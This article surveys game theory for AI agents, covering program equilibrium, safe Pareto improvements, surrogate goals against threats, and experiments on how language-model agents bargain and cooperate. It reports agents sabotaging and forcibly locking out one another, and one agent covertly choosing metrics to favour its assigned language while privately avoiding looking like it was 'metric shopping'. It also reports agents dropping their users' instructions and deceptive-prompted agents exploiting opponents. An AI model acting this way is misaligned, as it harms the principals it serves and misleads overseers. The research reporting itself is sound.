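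Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support many other outcomes, as long as each principal gets at least as much as the others could hold them to. In the book swap that minimum is $1, so a program equilibrium could have one agent always send its book and the other send its own only half the time. The collectors would then average $1.50 and $3.50. In the bicycle game, where agents open modestly or hard, the minimum is $10, so programs could enforce an even split of the $40 surplus or a $30–$10 split in either direction. Programs can make any of these agreements binding, but the principals still have to choose one.

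The exact-copy program is also fragile. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld explains that an extra space in one program is enough to stop the two from cooperating. A different wording of the same rule, such as "If the programs differ, keep the book. Otherwise, send it," has the same effect. Principals who talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but firms that build complex agents separately are unlikely to write identical code.

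### Cooperation between different programs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what the other program will do rather than to how its code is written. One of them, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

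Given enough computing time, two FairBots will send each other their books, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let *P* be the statement that both send their books. If there is a proof of *P*, each FairBot can find a proof that the other will send, so both will send and *P* will be true. The proof system can derive this from the programs' text, which means it can prove that "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true." By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and both programs find it and send their books.

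The two programs can use different programming languages and, within limits, different proof systems. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

A self-interested principal could do better than FairBot, which sends a book even to a program that would have sent its own regardless. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would keep its book when facing a program that always keeps its own. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot. Against a program that always sends its book, it keeps its own and gets $4 instead of $3.

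*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces the proofs with simulation. If two programs only simulate each other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on forever. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating with a small probability, say 5%, without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 20 simulations on average. The last simulated program cooperates, the one before it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both programs always send their books.

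A program that always keeps its book would average $1.15 against this one, compared with $3 for cooperating. Oesterheld compares the method to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that the simulation-based programs also cooperate with the proof-based ones.

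Simulation gets harder with more players, because each program has to simulate several others, which simulate several more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) by giving all programs the same random numbers. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

### Language models that write and read programs

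In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict what such programs will do. They showed models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with about 88% correct. It still got 84% right after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless text. A principal would need to predict how the other program will treat her own, which is harder.

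In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, then revised them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some agents aimed only to maximize their payoff. Others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was told to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't earn much more than them.

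The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version. After that, they relied mainly on how the opponent had played, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and more like tit for tat. Tit for tat doesn't need to read code, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the programs cooperated because they could read each other's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that only maximized their payoff always took over.

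A real shopping agent is harder to read than these short programs. Its behavior depends on a large neural network as well as its instructions, and it may be impossible to prove what that network will do. The other side also needs to know that the program it has read is the one that will run. A trusted marketplace could run both programs, but the principals would then depend on a third party again.

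Even partial information about each other may help agents cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, simulated programs that had only rough information about what kind of opponent they faced. When more information was available, equilibria could support more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged as successful programs spread. Rival sellers could use the same transparency to keep prices high. Sellers already do a simple version of this when they promise to match any competitor's price. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, such promises can make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

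### Improving the game without predicting the result

Binding agreements don't settle who gets what. If the bicycle's seller and buyer each expect their own agent to win $30, neither will agree to an even split. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a way for principals to gain without resolving this disagreement. In a *safe Pareto improvement*, the principals jointly change their agents' instructions so that each principal does at least as well as before, however the agents would have played the original game.

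In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. Each representative can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army.

| | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
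| **Yield, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better than not having one whatever the other country does, so both representatives raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3. Each representative would like to demand while the other yields, and the countries can't predict the outcome.

Under the new instructions, neither representative may raise an army, and both must treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. The representatives face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs, so they should demand or yield just as they would have with armies. But conflicting demands without armies actually give each country a payoff of 1.

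| What the representatives do | Countries' utilities with armies | Countries' utilities without armies |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **First demands, second yields** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **First yields, second demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both yield** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, so they don't need to know which row will occur. If the representatives choose at random as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each demands a quarter of the time. The original game then leads to war one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1.

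A country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion, so the instructions must be conditional. Each country can tell its representative to play the new game if the other's instructions match, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be supported by some program equilibrium, as long as the original game would give each principal at least the minimum that Tennenholtz's theorem requires.

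The argument also depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose a strictly dominated option, meaning one that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does, and removing such options does not change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the utilities.

The second assumption is doubtful for language models. In Zhu, Shah and Parkes's auction experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 bid differently when the same rules were described in a new way. Schelling's focal points raise a similar problem for people, since an option's name can make it stand out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should be part of the game's description, but they leave it out of their model.

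The bicycle's seller and buyer could use the same method. They could agree on a price of $80 if both agents open hard, but tell the agents to treat that outcome as worth only $5 to each side. The agents would then open as before, and a clash would give each principal $20 instead of $5. If the agents responded to the real payoffs, opening hard would be the dominant strategy for both, and the price would always be $80. A seller whose agent would have won $30 would then lose $10 by joining the agreement.

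*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses payments instead of giving agents a false goal. It starts with a game of chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so the second player never does it. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, which the players could share.

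The players agree to choose only the words "dare" and "swerve", and commit to actions and payments that depend on the words.

| Words chosen | Original utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First dares, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first player says "dare" and the second says "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. Every new utility is halfway between the old one and 5. The players' incentives therefore keep the same structure, but no outcome is worse for either player than before.

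Payments between the two sides can't improve the bicycle game in this way. Three of its four outcomes already share out the full $40, so their totals can't rise, and no change of scale can raise the fourth without changing those three. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if an outsider will bet on the result, improvements exist in essentially every game where the total isn't fixed. In randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements much more common than earlier methods did.

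Principals may still refuse a safe improvement. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) notes that if a clash becomes less harmful, the other principal may tell its agent to demand more. A principal could address this by joining only if the other agent's demands are the same as they would have been had the principal stayed out. The parties may also prefer different improvements and have to bargain over which one to adopt.

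### Threats and early commitments

Being able to make commitments can also prevent agreement. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each lock in a demand for 60% of something before seeing what the other has done. In the bicycle sale, each agent would demand $24 of the $40 surplus, so there would be no deal.

An agent that reads the other's program first can avoid the clash by accepting the remaining $16. But then both principals want to commit first, as they did when each could bind its agent to open hard. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that the assistants that commit "the *fastest* and the *hardest*" will serve their own principals best, possibly at other people's expense.

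Commitments also make threats more credible. Suppose the buyer threatens to post a damaging review unless the seller accepts $60. Once she refuses, he gains nothing by posting it, so she has reason to doubt him. If his agent will post the review automatically and he can't stop it, she must take the threat seriously. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that such commitments may be credible only if humans can't intervene, which gives people a reason to hand control to agents. A false alarm could then lead an agent to carry out a threat when nobody wants it to.

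One proposed defense is a *surrogate goal*, which Oesterheld first developed in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The seller could give her agent a new goal, such as preserving a worthless file, and have it care slightly more about the file than about her reputation. A blackmailer would then do better to threaten the file. The agent should concede as often as before, so the blackmailer loses nothing by switching. If the agent refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the seller loses only the file. The defense fails if the blackmailer doesn't believe that the agent cares about the file.

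### Three agents and one codebase

The agents in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment had no binding commitments and had to settle a conflict by themselves. Three copies of the same model worked on one piece of software for four hours. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested.

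All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Some episodes ended when one agent shut the others out by force, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce that all three accepted. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

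That figure describes how the episodes ended, and the agents could do a lot of damage before then. In some of the Mythos 5 episodes, one agent shut the others out and later reversed this before they agreed to a truce. The agents were copies of one model, so the results may not apply to agents from different companies. Even copies don't always cooperate, since in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, agents that could talk to one another all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

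In many of the successful episodes, the agents explained that their instructions conflicted, undid the damage and asked a human to step in. That probably served their principals best, since three colleagues could choose a programming language in a short conversation.

In several episodes with Mythos 5, however, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest over which language made the software perform best. In one case, the agent that had been assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents kept to the agreement, abandoning their users' instructions.

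## Do language-model agents play as game theory predicts?

The prediction that both agents will keep their books in a one-off swap rests on three assumptions. Each agent has stable preferences that a utility function can describe. Each picks a best response, the option with the highest expected utility given its beliefs about the others. Each also treats the other's choice as independent of its own, so it doesn't expect the other to act differently if it changes its own move. In the bicycle game, where each agent opens modestly or hard, the best opening depends on the other agent's, so predicting an equilibrium also requires assuming that the agents' beliefs about each other are correct.

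Researchers use equilibrium both as a prediction and as a benchmark. If agents do something else, the prediction is wrong, but researchers can still use the benchmark to measure how much the agents' principals lost, as Liang and Xu did for their supply contracts. Principals can also gain when agents depart from equilibrium, as the two collectors do when both their agents send their books.

### Are the models' preferences stable?

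Inconsistent preferences can cost a principal money. Suppose an agent prefers bicycle A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader could charge it $1 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, leaving it with the bicycle it started with and $3 less.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found few such cycles when 12 models chose between investment portfolios. The models also never favored a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk. But adding a plainly worse third portfolio often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other. On a scale where 1 means the extra option made no difference, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. The models usually still preferred the same one of the original two, so a seller who added bad options to a list would mainly sway agents that were close to indifferent. The models had to answer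 with a single letter and no reasoning, which may have made them less consistent than in normal use.

Other tests seem to disagree about whether one ranking can describe a model's choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single utility ranking to each of seven models and predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every model it tested made inconsistent choices that no single ranking with random noise could explain. For example, if a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, such a ranking implies that it picks A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 65% of the time breaks this rule, but a single ranking still predicts most of its choices.

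An agent also needs a consistent picture of its principal's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments of a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. An agent could therefore bargain flawlessly and still be working from an inconsistent picture of what its principal wants.

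### Best replies and correct beliefs

The best models play almost as the theory predicts in games of pure conflict. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new card games with betting, so that models couldn't rely on memorized solutions. In the 27 games they could solve exactly, five leading models broke even against the equilibrium strategy, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a best reply in 99.1% of its decisions.

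A player can break even in this way without randomizing as the equilibrium requires. In matching pennies, someone who always plays heads breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but would lose every round to an opponent who noticed the habit. The models in the betting games rarely randomized as the equilibrium requires, but Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this in the top models.

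Models also played against fixed programs, which separates an agent's beliefs about its opponent from its response to those beliefs. On a scale from the worst possible response (0) to the best (1), GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 when it couldn't see the opposing program and about 1 when it could, which shows that it responded well when it knew the opponent's program. The much weaker Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 in both cases, so the information didn't help it.

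GPT-4, a 2023 model, sometimes failed to act on a correct belief. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested it alongside Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models. In one ten-round game, two players with different favorite events scored only when they chose the same one. The player whose favorite it was got 10 points, and the other got 7. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two events, as people often do, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite. It averaged 5 points a round, when it could have averaged 8.5 by alternating too. GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves, and it coordinated better when the prompt asked for a prediction before each choice.

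GPT-4 was also unforgiving in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. After a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. This is close to what game theory predicts, which is defection in every round. Defecting is best in the last round because it can't affect any later round. Both players know this, so cooperating in round nine can't lead to cooperation in round ten, and the same argument works back to round one.

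Newer models often don't play as this argument predicts. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round of ten-round cooperation games, while people typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Affonso can't tell whether Claude values cooperation for its own sake, in which case the game's points aren't its real utilities, or doesn't reason backward from the end. Either way, cooperating in the final round loses points for a principal who cares only about points. The models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial in each condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

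### Similar totals from different bargaining

An agent's results can look normal even when its bargaining is unusual. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built Bayesian program play the same game. Groups of three traded colored chips, as in *Choose Your Agent*. For most colors, each player knew only its own values. The researchers had no practical way to compute an equilibrium, so they compared each group's total gain with the most that a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve without making anyone worse off.

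GPT-4o matched people, with both achieving between 54% and 69% of that maximum, depending on the number of colors. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved only 42% to 45%. The Bayesian programs did best, with 74% to 80%.

People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models were cautious and made concessions. They sometimes offered as many as five chips for one or proposed trades that would lose them money, and other copies of the model usually accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

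The Bayesian program chose the trade with the highest expected gain, after estimating how likely the others were to accept. It assumed the others would accept any profitable trade. This was true because each group contained only one type of player, so a Bayesian program always faced copies of itself. People may turn down profitable trades that seem unfair, so the program might have done worse against them. The unmixed groups also hid the losses from GPT-4o's concessions, since whatever one copy gave away, another received. Against a tougher opponent, its principal would have borne those losses. Both language models date from May 2024.

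### Adding rules to agents' messages

Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different firms find each other and exchange messages, but it doesn't check whether their deals make sense. Albayaydh and Zhao added formal bargaining rules to these messages, and software that checks each message before delivering it. They tested two small Llama models, with 30 trials in each condition.

In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 150, or 75% of the maximum. When the models negotiated freely, their deals averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum. With the rules and the checks, the averages rose to 78% and 83%, and every negotiation ended in a deal. The checks made results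 more consistent, but the agents still missed trades that would have helped both sides.

The other task was a second-price auction in which the bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions, but the winning bids differed. One model's winning bid was always exactly 90, while the other's ranged from 75 to 100 and was 90 only once. These errors cost nothing against honest rivals, but a bid of 100 would have lost money against a rival who bid 95.

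### When the other player is a copy

Copies of one model don't fit the assumption of independent choices well, because they share the same training and often do the same thing in similar situations. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, and each tried to get its jobs through by checking the queue up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The simultaneous defections in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma fit this pattern, though the company gives no figures for them. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

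In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. But if two copies of an agent always choose alike, neither can change its choice without the other changing too. In the book swap, the copies will either both send or both keep, and each collector does better if the copies send.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should take this into account. *Causal decision theory* recommends keeping the book, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. *Evidential decision theory* recommends sending it, because an agent that sends has evidence that its copy will send too.

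*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidential argument to agents that are only partly alike. In a *similarity equilibrium*, no agent gains by switching strategy if each of the others makes the same switch with probability *b*. When *b* is 0, a similarity equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the agents choose whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. In the book swap, sending a book costs a collector $1 and receiving one brings $3, so the agents should send if *b* is more than 1/3.

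Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, and each always cooperated once it reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but not at all at higher levels. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff rather than the common good, so they seem to have cooperated because they expected to gain from it.

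Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when the similarity score supposedly came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which gave them no sound reason to cooperate. A dishonest principal could exploit such an agent by inventing a high score and then defecting. Among real scores, those based on moral choices or personality tests recovered about 72% of the benefit of full cooperation, while those based on a difficult academic exam recovered almost none.

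Correlation can therefore help when agents gain by making the same choice and recognize that they are likely to do so. It harms them when they need to make different choices, as with the shared queue or the two cars that both took the autobahn. It could also help rival sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

### Will training and competition make the theory true?

Defenders of the theory can argue that these departures are temporary, because developers will train agents to earn more and principals will abandon agents that lose them money. The remaining agents should then play close to equilibrium. The betting games support this argument for pure conflict, since newer models mostly did better in them. For repeated games, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents that predict opponents from past play and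 respond well to those predictions will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. But repeated games can have many equilibria, as the two bicycle shops' game did, so this result isn't enough to predict what the shops' customers will pay.

Cooperation shows no such steady trend. Affonso found that it fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between successive generations of small OpenAI models, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. More capable models may also move away from Nash equilibrium when they play against copies of themselves. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability went with more favorable attitudes toward evidential decision theory.

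To select good agents, principals also have to notice which ones serve them badly. Participants in Project Deal rated deals made by the weaker and stronger agents almost equally fair. Even a principal who compares results may not choose the agent that plays best by the theory's standards. In Fershtman and Judd's duopoly, owners who kept whichever agent earned the most would have kept one that sold more than a profit-maximizer would.
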